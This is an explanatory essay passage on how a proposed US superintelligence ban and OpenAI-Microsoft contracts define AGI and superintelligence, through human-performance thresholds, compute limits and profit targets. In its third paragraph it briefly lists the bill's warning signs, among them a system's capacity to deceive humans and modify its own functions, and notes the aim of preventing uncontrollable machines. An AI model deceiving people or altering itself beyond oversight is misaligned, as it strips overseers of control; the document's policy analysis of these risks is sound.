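The first version of the ban, summarised in Sanders and Casar's one-page *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a low bar for superintelligence. It would have outlawed a system that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the bill was announced on the day OpenAI released Astra. If Brockman's "AGI" meant a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, the ban would have covered Astra.

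The version in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* raises the threshold to exceeding human performance across most domains, without specifying which humans. If the comparison is with the typical adult, a prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already qualify, since they know far more than most people about almost any academic subject. A developer could answer that specialists still outperform the models at many things, if the comparison is with the best person in each domain. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. US courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid, so this part of the ban might not survive unless it specifies the comparison group.

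The alternative condition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, is closer to the bill's purpose, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes as stopping companies from building machines that humans can't control. A system could meet this condition while being worse than most people at many things. But nobody can test it directly, so regulators would have to rely on warning signs. The bill lists these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Deception would need a careful definition, because a program that bluffs at poker already deceives humans.

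For its temporary pause on advanced AI, the bill uses computing power instead. The Standard gives the threshold in the House version as 10<sup>25</sup> operations during training, a limit the new department could adjust every year. A company can work out before training whether it will exceed the limit, and no one has to find a representative sample of humans. The drawback is that the amount of computation used to train a system doesn't directly measure what the system can do.

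Contracts can also define AGI without comparing AI to people. The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A moderately capable system with enough paying customers could meet that condition when a more capable one that OpenAI gave away would not. In October 2025, the two companies announced revised terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement gave no standard for the panel to apply, so the experts would first have to agree on what AGI means.
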